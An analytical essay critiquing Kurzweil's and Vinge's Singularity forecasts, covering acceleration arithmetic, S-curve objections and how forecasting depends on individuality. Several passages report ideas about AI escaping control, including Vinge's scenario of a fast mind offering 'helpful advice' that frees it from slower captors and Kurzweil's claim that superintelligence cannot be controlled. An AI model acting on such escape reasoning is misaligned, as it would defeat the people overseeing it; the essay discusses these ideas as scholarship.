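# Kurzweil's Singularity and the claim that individuality and prediction break down

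## What the Singularity claim says

The technological Singularity is a hypothesised period in which greater-than-human intelligence drives technical change and transforms human life. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, did the most to popularise the idea. Both hold that once intelligence far beyond ours drives events, the future will be hard or impossible for people living now to foresee. They also hold that it may no longer make sense to describe events in terms of separate, lasting human individuals.

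### From von Neumann to Good

The word "singularity" reached print in this sense through an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician behind game theory and much early computing, who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir for the American Mathematical Society, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating pace of technology and of change in human life. Ulam wrote that this pace appeared to be approaching an "essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them "could not continue".

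Ulam's account is one sentence of paraphrase, with no date and no indication of who supplied the word "singularity". He was also working to a deadline, and when he sent a first draft to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, he admitted that he had written it in haste (Ulam, 1957). The remark doesn't mention thinking machines or forecasting. Vinge (1993) quoted it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and concluded that von Neumann had normal progress in mind, not the creation of superhuman intellect. Just before the remark, Ulam quotes von Neumann's worry that curiosity about science might cease and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". The conversation may well have been more about changing ways of life than about the limits of foresight.

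The British statistician I. J. Good introduced machines into the argument. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, which could design better ones again. Good called this run of improvement an "intelligence explosion" and argued that it would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good (1959) had sketched the idea earlier in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, where he wrote that whether the explosion led to utopia or to extermination would depend on how the machines handled the problem.

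The argument's weak point is its last step, because "better" may mean only slightly better. If the first machine's successor gains 10 points on some scale of intelligence, the next one 5, the next 2.5, and so on, then every machine designs a superior one forever, but the total gain stays below 20 points. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) identifies two further assumptions: that intelligence can be measured and compared across systems, and that nothing (a disaster, a ban, a lack of interest) keeps the machines from using their capacity. "Design" also covers several kinds of improvement. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, separates improvement in software from improvement in chip technology and in chip production, which is slowest because it involves building new factories.

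Good's claim about prediction was also modest, since he professed ignorance only about how later machines would be engineered. He expected his own theory of the brain to explain part of the first machine's behaviour. Machines would design the later ones, and he asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

### Singularities and horizons

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no value or stops behaving smoothly. For example, y = 1/x has no value at x = 0. As x rises towards zero from the left, y falls ever faster, reaching −1,000 at x = −0.001. Just past zero, at x = 0.001, y is 1,000. Someone who knew only the trend on the left would have no reason to expect large positive values on the right, but someone who knew the formula could calculate them. Extrapolating a trend can therefore fail at a singularity even when a theory that covers both sides can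 predict what lies beyond it.

An "essential" singularity, in the technical sense, is much more erratic. In any neighbourhood of zero, however small, the function e^(1/z), with z a complex number, comes arbitrarily close to every value. It is unclear whether Ulam meant this or used "essential" in its everyday sense, but he did describe von Neumann's forecasting in similar terms, as "a sort of analytic continuation" of history. Analytic continuation extends a function from a region where it is known into a neighbouring one, but along a single line of dates it cannot pass through a singular point.

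In physics, singularities are associated with black holes, regions of space-time from which nothing, not even light, can escape. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes*, black holes generally contain a singularity at their centre. Specialists disagree over the exact definition, but a singularity in some way signals a breakdown of the geometry of space-time. Stephen Hawking, in a passage that the Long Now Foundation quotes, wrote that the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down at a singularity.

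The event horizon, as distinct from the singularity, is the surface that divides the region of no return from the rest of the universe. Lumen Learning's *Black Holes*, a textbook chapter, compares it to the horizon on Earth, below which objects drop out of sight. Davide Castelvecchi, answering a reader of Science News, explained that a person falling in would cross the horizon and experience the inside, but no signal from there would get out.

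In notes for a talk, Vinge (2005) drew on both mathematics and physics to explain his choice of name. At a mathematical singularity, some regularity fails, though nothing need become infinite. In physics, the rules change and what comes after is "intrinsically less knowable". The claim about forecasting, however, requires the idea of a horizon. A theory fails for every observer at a singularity, whereas at a horizon the laws still hold and the limit depends on the observer's position. By analogy, life after the Singularity could be orderly and intelligible to those living it, even though people today cannot understand it. A prediction horizon is therefore a point in the future beyond which forecasts lose most or all of their information.

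The analogy with a black hole's event horizon does not prove that there is a point beyond which prediction fails. No signals reach us from any part of the future, so forecasters already rely on inference. A physicist outside a black hole can likewise calculate a fair amount about a traveller who has crossed the horizon. Anyone who thinks that we cannot predict what lies beyond the Singularity has to show that inference fails there.

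### Acceleration, superintelligence and unpredictability

By the 2000s people were using the word "Singularity" for several different theses. In *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its dangers, sorted them into schools and gave each a core thesis and a bolder one.

| School and advocates | Core thesis | Bolder thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, so one can date new technologies with fair precision |
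| Event horizon (Vinge) | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future different in kind | Knowing what a superhuman mind would do takes a mind at least as clever, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, until physical limits intervene |

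Yudkowsky argued that the core theses support one another but the bolder ones tend to conflict. A forecaster who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines to 2099 is predicting what the event-horizon school calls unpredictable. She also assumes a pace that the intelligence-explosion school thinks is far too slow.

In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), Anders Sandberg counted nine meanings of the term. Only one, the prediction horizon, is directly about foresight. Another is the inflexion point, when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow. Yudkowsky had already complained that this usage was a definition with no argument attached. Sandberg also lists a shift to a new form of organisation. His biological examples include the evolution of multicellular life, in which smaller systems merged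 and came to depend on the larger whole. He notes that something similar might happen to people, which would have more to do with individuality than with speed.

The most literal meaning of "singularity" is infinite progress in a finite time. Chalmers illustrates this by supposing that machines of human-level intelligence need two years of their own working time to design a processor twice as fast. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then run at double speed, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. After 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, the formula gives infinite speed. Physical law rules that out, as Chalmers says, though speeds far beyond the human may remain possible. Sandberg thinks few people, if any, believe in the infinite version, and regrets that the name has led some to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

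The question of forecasting requires distinguishing between acceleration, superintelligence (an intelligence far beyond the best human minds across nearly all intellectual work) and unpredictability. Acceleration can happen with only human minds, as in Ulam's remark, and a smooth accelerating curve may be easier to forecast than a slow, irregular one.

Superintelligence can arrive even if progress doesn't accelerate. In one of Sandberg's models, human intelligence stays at a constant X while machine intelligence grows linearly, Y = a + bt. Machines match humans at t = (X − a)/b and then pull ahead at a constant rate. The change would still seem sudden to observers, because people are bad at distinguishing between levels of intelligence well below their own.

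Superintelligence need not bring unpredictability either. Chalmers's argument for its arrival has no premise about what anyone can foresee, and if a superintelligence's owners used it only for pure mathematics, forecasts of the wheat harvest might stay about as good as before. Ordinary politics can also be unpredictable without superintelligence, as it was for von Neumann. Ulam testified that most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were amazingly correct. After the war, however, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely almost at once, and he was wrong.

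### The strong claim, the weak claim and concept failure

The strong claim is that nobody can now know anything useful about the world after the Singularity. Someone who believes this has no reason to put the chance that the Earth will have forests a century after the Singularity at 10 percent rather than 90. The weak claim is that this world is harder to predict than past futures were, but that some useful predictions are still possible. For example, a forecaster might miss the world's energy use by a factor of a hundred, where earlier forecasters missed by a factor of two, and still be right that machines will need energy.

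Without the word "useful", the strong claim is very probably false. If relativity holds, nothing can spread faster than light, so the volume within reach after a time t is at most that of a sphere of radius ct, or 4πc³t³/3. Sandberg infers that growth which depends on resources must eventually slow from an exponential to a power of t at most. This is a fairly secure forecast about what follows the Singularity, but it doesn't help with practical decisions such as planning a pension. The disagreement is about how far prediction can go beyond such physical limits towards the questions that people actually ask.

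In concept failure, by contrast, a forecast fails because its terms, such as "person" or "lifespan", no longer refer to anything definite. A 1903 forecast of Austria-Hungary's population in 2000 could not have been too high or too low, because the empire no longer existed in 2000. Even complete information about that year would not have helped. One could still rescue the forecast by stipulating that it covered everyone living within the empire's 1903 borders, which gives a definite number. So concept failure need not end forecasting, but someone has to choose new terms, and a careful forecaster may be able to do so in advance.

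### What forecasts assume about individuals

The terms most at risk depend on individuality, the assumption that minds are separate, persist through time, can be counted and keep roughly the same capacity. Forecasters rarely state this assumption because it has nearly always been true.

Calculating life expectancy depends on individuality. Demographers imagine 100,000 newborns, apply the current death rate at each age, add up the years the group lives, and divide by 100,000. The division requires countability. Counting all the years from birth to death as one person's requires persistence, and treating each death as the end of exactly one life requires separateness.

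Now suppose that someone copies her mind at the age of 30. The original dies at 80, and the copy stops 200 years after the original's birth. These facts allow three answers about lifespan, depending on how we count people and their years. If the two are one person, who lives until both have stopped, her lifespan is 200 years. If the copy is a new person whose life starts at the copying, the lifespans are 80 and 170 years, and the mean is 125. If each has a claim to the first 30 years, the lifespans are 80 and 200 years, and the mean is 140.

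Votes per person raise the same counting problem, and separateness matters even more for them. "One person, one vote" spreads influence evenly only while nobody can make a thousand like-minded copies of herself just before an election. Using a headcount to measure thought or work also assumes stable capacity. An economist who projects output as the number of workers times output per worker assumes that a worker's ability is roughly fixed, apart from some steady improvement. If some minds ran a thousand times faster than others, even an exact count of workers could be nearly useless for estimating how much work gets done.

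These assumptions can fail separately. Fast minds that never copied themselves would cause problems for the economist but not for the census, while minds that copied themselves but ran at ordinary human speed would affect the census first. Philosophers tend to approach the matter from the point of view of the person involved. Chalmers asks whether a person's identity survives a move onto new technology, because the answer affects what part people now alive could play in a post-Singularity world. A forecaster can leave that question open if she states how she counts persons, and she doesn't need to count them to forecast how much electricity all minds consume.

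## Kurzweil's 2005 book: a horizon he says we can see past

Kurzweil brought the Singularity to a wide readership in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*. In its first chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), he defines it as a future period in which technological change is so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. This definition doesn't mention prediction, and *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* finds it vaguer than the older usage, which referred to superintelligence and the failure of prediction. Kurzweil discusses the limits of prediction only late in the chapter, where he says that we can't look past the Singularity's event horizon and make complete sense of what lies beyond. By that point he has already forecast much of what lies beyond it, including the fate of the universe.

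### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that evolution speeds up by its nature and that technology continues biological evolution by faster means. Each stage creates capacities that the next stage uses. He divides history into six epochs: physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and the spread of intelligence through the universe. The Singularity begins with the fifth.

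Kurzweil gives the law two rates. The pace of paradigm shifts (changes in fundamental technical approach) doubles every decade. The power of information technology, measured by speed, capacity and what a dollar buys, doubles about every year. This second rate also rises over time, because cheaper technology attracts more investment.

Kurzweil thinks most forecasters go wrong by assuming that the current pace will continue. In 1990 some biochemists doubted that anyone could transcribe the human genome in 15 years, because they had just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of it. At a constant pace the job would have taken 10,000 years. But if output doubles every year, the total after 14 years is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 8,192 = 16,383 ten-thousandths, which is more than the whole genome.

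### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's most striking sum uses the slower rate, with the pace of progress doubling each decade. One "year of progress" is what a calendar year yields at the pace of 2000, so the pace is 2 in 2010, 4 in 2020 and 1,024 in 2100. Counting every decade at its closing pace gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years of progress in the twenty-first century, which fits his "on the order of twenty thousand". This overcounts because the pace is lower until the end of each decade. Integrating the continuous curve gives (10/ln 2) × (1,024 − 1), or about 14,800.

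The same two methods can check his other figures:

| Quantity | Kurzweil's figure | Decades at closing pace | Continuous growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in the twentieth century | About 20 years | 20 | 14.4 |
| Calendar time for the next 20 years of progress after 2000 | 14 years | 10 | 12.5 |
| Calendar time for the 20 after that | 7 years | 5 | 6.6 |
| Calendar time for a century of progress from 2000 | 25 years | 25 | 29.9 |
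| Progress in the twenty-first century | About 20,000 years | 20,460 | 14,800 |

The closing-pace count reproduces three of the five figures. The other two, 14 and 7, are closer to what continuous growth would give. Either way, the twenty-first century has 1,024 times as much progress as the twentieth, because ten doublings separate them.

The figures of 14 and 7 years are easy to misread as the start of a series that keeps halving. Bess, in *Appendix L*, an online supplement to his own book, takes the series literally and finds that the reasoning "quickly veers into the absurd". If each further 20 years of progress took half as long as the last, the intervals 14 + 7 + 3.5 + … would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. This does not happen if the pace doubles every ten years. The intervals are then 12.5, 6.6, 4.5, 3.4 and 2.8 years, and their sum grows without limit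 because they shrink more and more gradually.

A bigger problem is that a year of progress has no agreed measure. One can count calculations per dollar, but to count paradigm shifts, one must list them and judge them equally important. The total also depends heavily on the doubling time. If the pace doubles every 15 years instead of every ten, the century contains about 2,200 years of progress rather than 14,800.

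Kurzweil expects machine intelligence to keep progress accelerating when people can no longer think fast enough. He writes that scientists a million times more intelligent and a million times faster would achieve a century of progress in an hour. A million hours is 114 years, so the arithmetic works if progress depends only on thinking time. But a five-year drug trial would still take five years, however fast the scientists running it could think.

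### Finite growth and the missing knee

In 2100 the pace would still be finite, at 1,024 times that of 2000, so a year's progress at the 2000 rate would take about eight and a half hours. Kurzweil claims only that growth will be so fast that the changes will *appear* to rupture human history.

However, he claims that an exponential curve has a "knee", the stage when the trend becomes noticeable, shortly before it turns explosive. In 2005 he thought several trends were reaching that stage. His illustration plots technological capability from 0 to 160 against time from 0 to 10 and labels the bend.

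An exponential has no such special point. Write the pace of progress as y = 2^(t/10), with t in years since 2000. Moving s years along the curve gives

2^((t + s)/10) = 2^(s/10) × 2^(t/10),

which is the same curve multiplied by a constant. A chart of 1900 to 2000 whose vertical axis ends at 1 therefore looks exactly like a chart of 2000 to 2100 whose axis ends at 1,024. The line reaches a tenth of the chart's height in 1967 on the first and in 2067 on the second. Each drawing does have a place where the line bends most sharply (where it climbs at about 35 degrees), but changing the scale of either axis moves it. Anyone who wants to find the bend at the present day can draw a chart that ends a few decades from now.

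In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, a reply to the writer Kevin Kelly, Kurzweil (2006) conceded that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" but argued that its effects change. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists were interested. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million along a curve of the same shape, with far greater consequences. This is a reasonable account of a threshold, but the threshold depends on how many connected computers it takes to change commerce or politics, and the curve doesn't show that number.

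Kurzweil introduces exponential growth with a parable that works in the same way. Lily pads that double every few days cover less than 1 percent of a lake when its owner leaves on holiday. He returns a few weeks later to find the lake completely covered and his fish dead. Seven doublings take the pads from 1/128 of the surface to all of it. The owner's surprise depends on the size of the lake, and so does the end of the growth, because the pads run out of room once they cover the surface.

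### Modis's objections

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster whose data Kurzweil uses, thinks that all such growth runs into a limit. In *The Singularity Myth* (2005) he called the book one of the most serious on the subject but said that it lacked scientific rigour. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argued that natural growth follows an S-curve. In the simplest kind, the logistic curve, the rate of growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still to come:

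X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))).

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and α sets the steepness. While the S-curve is far below its ceiling, it is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. When the matching exponential is 15 percent above the S-curve, the S-curve has reached 13 percent of its ceiling and can grow only about another sevenfold.

Modis reinterprets the knee as the point when a trend begins to affect society very seriously. He places it at between 7 and 13 percent of the ceiling for American oil production, transistors per chip and world population. For oil he chooses the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses in personal transport. He concludes that a trend at its knee can grow by a factor of 14 at most, too little to produce a Singularity by mid-century.

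This estimate is arbitrary in the same way as Kurzweil's knee, because Modis chooses where each knee falls. He also assumes one of the ceilings by constraining the transistor curve to level off by the late 2020s. His population figures show how hard it is to find a ceiling from early data. A curve fitted to 1900–2009 levels off below about 10 billion people, whereas one fitted to the last two thousand years has a ceiling of 1.75 trillion, with an uncertainty of up to 75 percent either way. Computing has since improved by far more than the factor of 14. Kurzweil (2024), in *The Singularity is Nearer*, reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, when he thought computing was near its knee. However, Modis's ceiling for chips was for the number of transistors, and the cost of computing can also fall in other ways.

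Kurzweil and Vinge both wrote responses to the chapter for *Singularity Hypotheses*, the volume edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. Modis reports that Kurzweil had already accepted in 2005 that exponential trends eventually flatten into S-curves, but expected this to happen long after the Singularity. Kurzweil also argued that when one technology saturates, another takes over and starts a new S-curve. Modis replies that the whole series forms a larger S-curve, which also saturates.

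Kurzweil and his critics agree that growth has a ceiling. In the book's *Epilogue* (2005), Kurzweil puts the universe's capacity at about 10^90 calculations per second. The important question is whether growth stops before or after machines greatly surpass people. Answering it takes physics and engineering, because the general form of an S-curve doesn't show where growth levels off.

Modis more seriously undermines the history of milestones, a central piece of evidence in Kurzweil's first chapter. Kurzweil plots major events from the origin of life to the personal computer, with years before the present on one axis and years until the next event on the other, both on logarithmic scales. The points form a roughly straight line. He then combines fifteen lists of events from different sources and says that the trend doesn't depend on his selection.

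Modis, who collected the lists, says only twelve of the fifteen were independent. He supplied the dates for one himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. He also admits that people remember recent events better than distant ones, which could explain the whole pattern. Someone had told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet.

The chart would point to the present even if every list were sound. Modis condensed the lists into 28 milestones. Each of the last seven intervals between them took up between 41 and 90 percent of the time then remaining before 2000. If each interval takes up a fixed share of the remaining time, events must crowd together at the present, whichever year counts as the present. If the share is half, for example, events 800, 400 and 200 years ago are followed by events 100, 50 and 25 years ago, with infinitely many before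 today. When Kelly cited an extension of Kurzweil's line into the future, Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid" because the time axis is logarithmic, and said the chart shows only that acceleration has occurred. He is right about the extension, but this also means we can't use the milestones to predict when a Singularity will come.

Modis used the milestones for forecasting, assuming that they were equally important and that the change each one introduced was inversely proportional to the time until the next. An exponential fit predicted milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with infinite change soon after. A logistic fit predicted the next in 2033 and another in 2078. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reports that none of the three milestones the exponential fit predicted for 2009, 2015 and 2018 has appeared, and he takes this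 as evidence against a Singularity.

The test has two weaknesses. First, his exponential rises with the number of milestones, not with calendar time, so each gap is a little less than half the one before and the gaps add up to a finite period. This is again the literal reading of 14, 7, 3.5, whereas a pace that doubles every decade never becomes infinite. Second, he set no rule in advance for what would count as a milestone, so someone who counts the rise of machine learning in the 2010s could score the same years differently.

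### What breaks down, and for whom

Kurzweil says the Singularity will appear as a rupture to unenhanced humans, his term for people who have not extended their thinking with technology. In a question-and-answer text for *The Singularity Is Near*, he says that it comes when technical progress is so fast that they can no longer follow it, and he dates this to 2045. His claim that the pace of progress doubles every decade doesn't single out that year. It puts the pace in 2045 at about 23 times that of 2000, or a year's progress at the 2000 rate every 16 days. He links the date instead to computing, predicting that the machine intelligence created in 2045 will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of the book.

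People can also forecast events that happen too fast for them to follow. A pension trustee can't follow trades that computers make in microseconds, but she can still estimate next year's dividends. To conclude that events are impossible to foresee because they are too fast to follow, one has to show that the details she misses change the totals she wants to estimate.

Kurzweil finds it "difficult, although not impossible" to look past the horizon, and thinks people can make meaningful statements about life on the other side. He therefore rejects the strong claim and accepts the weak one. In his reply to Kelly he gives two reasons, both based on black holes. The first is that Hawking radiation, the faint glow physicists expect black holes to emit, may carry information about the inside. The second is that we can use our intelligence to infer what the inside is like, and only this reason has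 a counterpart in forecasting.

Physicists can reason about the inside of a black hole because they have a well-tested theory of gravity, but forecasters have no comparable theory of minds much more powerful than their own. In the *Epilogue*, Kurzweil estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^19 calculations per second and that the civilisation of 2099 will perform 10^60, and he asks how we could imagine what that civilisation will think and do. He answers that conceptual thinking can still yield "meaningful insights" into the implications. Such insights are more trustworthy on some subjects than on others.

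Kurzweil expects that, beyond the horizon, intelligence will use the matter and energy near Earth for computation and then spread outwards at close to the maximum speed at which information can travel. Physics limits both processes, so the main uncertainty is whether the civilisation survives and wants to expand.

His claims about motives are much weaker. He says that superhuman intelligences will seem to biological people like devoted servants, and that satisfying human wishes will take only a trivial part of their capacity. In a dialogue he writes between himself and imagined characters, a woman from 2004 fears that biological people will fare no better than the rainforest. He replies that the biosphere contains less than a millionth of the solar system's matter and energy, and is worth keeping. This shows that a superintelligence would give up very little by preserving it, but not that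 it would want to. In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) also says that superintelligence "by its nature cannot be controlled", so he can't appeal to human control to guarantee the outcome.

### A horizon that moves with the observer

*The event horizon is near*, a short blog post, suggests that Kurzweil's Singularity is better described as an event horizon. A fixed observer outside sees something like a singularity, but to an observer falling in, the horizon always appears further down. Similarly, people who enhance their minds along the way may never experience a break.

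A simple model shows how this could work for forecasting. Suppose a forecaster can see through 20 years' worth of progress, measured at the pace of 2000, and that the pace doubles each decade. In 2000 she can see 12.5 calendar years ahead. If her abilities stay the same, she can see about seven months ahead in 2050 and one week ahead in 2100. If they grow in step with the pace of progress, she can always see 12.5 years ahead. The 20-year figure is invented, but the contrast between the two cases doesn't depend on it.

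Both versions of the forecaster have a horizon. A sailor's horizon also recedes as the ship advances, but it still hides what lies beyond it. So a horizon that moves with the observer can limit forecasting, provided we say whose it is and when she makes the forecast. Because it is a distance from her own present, it needn't coincide with a fixed date such as 2045. In the model, forecasts made in 2000 already fail in the second half of 2012, decades before any Singularity.

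Future enhancement doesn't help anyone see further ahead today. An investor deciding in 2026 whether to buy a 40-year bond can't use what an enhanced economist will know in 2065. If people become clever enough to keep up, they may live through the change without being bewildered, but that doesn't make it easier to predict beforehand.

### In what sense the future remains human

Kurzweil says that after the Singularity there will be no distinction between human and machine, yet our civilisation "will remain human". Both statements can be true if "human" changes its meaning, and he says our understanding of the term will move beyond its biological origins. He offers several new meanings, and whether "will remain human" is a useful forecast depends on which one is used.

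One is descent. In *Reinventing humanity* he argues that machine intelligence should count as human because it derives entirely from our human-machine civilisation. By this test, any machine that people build is human, even one that kills everyone, so the forecast rules out almost nothing. Biologists class birds as dinosaurs for a similar reason, but someone who knew only that sparrows are dinosaurs would know very little about how sparrows live.

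In the same article he says that this intelligence will draw at least partly on a human-made version of the human brain. That is more informative, because a mind built like ours might share some of our emotions and habits. But Kurzweil also expects such minds to redesign themselves repeatedly and quickly, so their original design is a poor guide to what they will be like later.

His first chapter has a third test. He writes that the quality that will remain unequivocally human is our species' drive to extend its physical and mental reach beyond its current limits. This is a real prediction, since a civilisation that stopped expanding would refute it. But it is a very weak one, because a society could meet the test while having no families, no work and no separate persons.

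Kurzweil divides intelligence into a biological part, whose capacity he treats as effectively fixed, and a nonbiological part that at least doubles each year, and concludes that the nonbiological part will predominate. His calculations don't rely on the word "human", so the division still works when one person has both kinds of intelligence. This is a good example of how to avoid concept failure, because the amount of computation in each material can still be counted even if the question "human or machine?" loses its meaning.

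Kurzweil's forecasts are harder to reconcile with the assumption of individuality. If people can keep adding to their intelligence, their capacity is no longer stable. He also expects machines to merge and separate again, so individuals may no longer be countable. He has a theory of what makes someone the same person over time, but his forecasts about matter and computation don't depend on it.

### What the 2024 book keeps and changes

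In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil keeps the six epochs and the date of 2045 but narrows the law of accelerating returns to the claim that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next easier to design. This version is easier to test because one can measure the price of computing without deciding what counts as a paradigm shift.

The figures he gives fit exponential growth, but at a slower rate than he described in 2005. An 11,200-fold improvement is about 13.5 doublings, or one every 16 months over the roughly 18 years between the books, which is also the rate he now gives. Yearly doubling would have produced about a 262,000-fold improvement, and he had expected the rate itself to increase.

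Kurzweil also repeats his claim about the knee in different words, saying that in the early 2020s we entered the "sharply steepening part of the exponential curve". This is no better as a claim about the curve than it was in 2005, but it is more plausible as a claim about effects, since by his account social media and smartphones now connect most of the world's population.

In 2005, Kurzweil wrote that the fifth epoch would begin with the Singularity. He now says it will begin when a machine passes the Turing test by conversing in text so well that people can't distinguish it from a human. He expects this by 2029, about 16 years before the Singularity.

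He has become more cautious about prediction. He calls "singularity" a metaphor for our inability to comprehend such a radical shift with our current intelligence, and adds that during the transition we will enhance our cognition quickly enough to adapt. In 2005 he emphasised that people could make meaningful statements about life after the Singularity. Now he writes that "we cannot say with confidence" what it will be like, and that our survival is in question if we fail to meet the challenges on the way. He still forecasts that in the sixth epoch intelligence will spread through the universe and turn ordinary matter into "computronium", which is matter arranged to compute as densely as possible.

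## Vinge's 1993 essay: an unknowable future and selves that copy and merge

Vinge had made a stronger claim than Kurzweil's twelve years earlier, in the essay Kurzweil drew on. He wrote that science-fiction writers had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future", and that their most diligent extrapolations now ended in the unknowable. His other reason for expecting the post-human world to be strange concerns what a self is, and would apply even if superhuman minds were perfectly friendly.

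### The opaque wall

Vinge first encountered the problem when writing stories. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) describes the hero of his 1966 story "Bookworm, Run!" as a chimpanzee raised to human intelligence. An author can write such a character by drawing on his own mind. But when Vinge offered a story about a superintelligent human, the editor John W. Campbell rejected it with the note "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

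In January 1983 Vinge turned the difficulty into a general claim in an opinion piece for the magazine Omni, which he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In the main passage, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he wrote that once we create intelligences greater than our own, history will reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He thought this already ruled out realistic stories about an interstellar future, and that a writer setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

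The wall depends on the order in which inventions arrive. Earlier writers could put godlike beings millions of years in the future, which left time for galactic empires before them. If superhuman intelligence comes before easy space travel, any realistic story about an interplanetary empire has to be set after superhuman intelligence appears. By 1993 Vinge thought that even interplanetary empires belonged to the post-human era.

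His novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) avoids the problem by skipping the event. Its characters pass through the period in stasis fields, as the SF Encyclopedia notes, and emerge after fifty million years to find an Earth without people. Some of them blame ecological collapse, nuclear war or aliens. In a passage quoted in *The Technological Singularity* (Stephens, 2015), one character argues instead that progress carried humanity away. By 2200, the character says, people could increase human intelligence itself. By mid-century they could probably reach any goal that can be stated objectively and without contradiction. Fifty years later they would still be striving, but not for anything we could understand. The character calls this a Singularity, "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied", and adds that the new models are beyond our intelligence.

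In the 1993 essay, Vinge calls the Singularity a point where "our models must be discarded". This leaves open whether people could find better ones, and the wording "our old models" in a slightly changed version, Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, leaves it more open. A better model may still work where extrapolation fails, as the formula does for y = 1/x. To conclude that the future is unknowable, Vinge needs the novel's further claim that the replacement models lie beyond human intelligence.

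Science-fiction writers' experience only weakly supports that claim. A story needs particular events and characters whose motives readers can follow, so the writers' trouble is good evidence that superhuman minds are hard to imagine in detail. But a forecaster can estimate that a civilisation will use more energy than ours without knowing what anyone in it wants or talks about.

### Four routes and a runaway

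Vinge begins with four ways to produce greater-than-human intelligence. Computers may "wake up", large networks and their users may wake up together, links between people and computers may become so close that the users count as superhuman, and biologists may improve the human intellect directly. He expected one of these to succeed within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

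He takes the number of routes as a reason for confidence. If each of the four independently had a 30 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent. But he points out that all except the biological route depend largely on better computer hardware. If those three succeed or fail together, the chance falls to 1 − 0.7², or 51 percent.

He also considers how they might all fail. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the hardware of 1992 could have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and the Singularity might never come. The physicist Roger Penrose had suggested that neurons exploit quantum effects, which could be another obstacle. According to Damien Broderick's *Excerpts from The Spike*, Vinge replied that engineers could learn to exploit the same effects, perhaps after some extra decades. He was interested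 in what people, or the machine itself, would build five months after that.

Vinge argues that progress will be much faster once superhuman minds drive it, and that it will include the creation of still more intelligent minds on a still shorter timescale. This is Good's intelligence explosion. Vinge compares the change with the rise of humankind. Animals can adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests every solution in the real world. People can ask "what if?" and test solutions in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He concludes that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would make the future as different from our past as we are from the lower animals.

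### Weak and strong superhumanity

Stated like this, the comparison is about speed, and Vinge argues that speed is not enough. He calls a mind that only thinks faster than ours weakly superhuman. Even such a mind would be hard to confine. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over the years, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. If this took him five years, less than three minutes would pass for his masters.

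Strong superhumanity, by contrast, is a difference in kind. Vinge admits that it is hard to say exactly what this would be like, and gives the example of a dog's mind running extremely fast. He implies that even a thousand years of "doggy living" would not produce a single human insight. In the NASA version of the essay, he adds that a dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it before speeding it up. So strong superhumanity depends on how a mind is organised, which the designers of new minds could presumably change.

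The dog example also shows a weakness in Vinge's comparison with animals. The step from animals to people introduced a new method, simulating events in the head. The next step, as Vinge describes it, speeds up that same method, which would produce people who think very fast. Their world could be hard to forecast because so much would happen in a year, but we could follow their thoughts if someone slowed them down. To argue that the future is unintelligible, Vinge has to assume that strongly superhuman minds will appear as well.

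### What the animal analogy proves

If we grant that assumption, the rise of humankind proves that at least once on Earth, one kind of mind has fallen so far behind another that it couldn't anticipate what the other would do, as when chimpanzees failed to foresee the steam engine.

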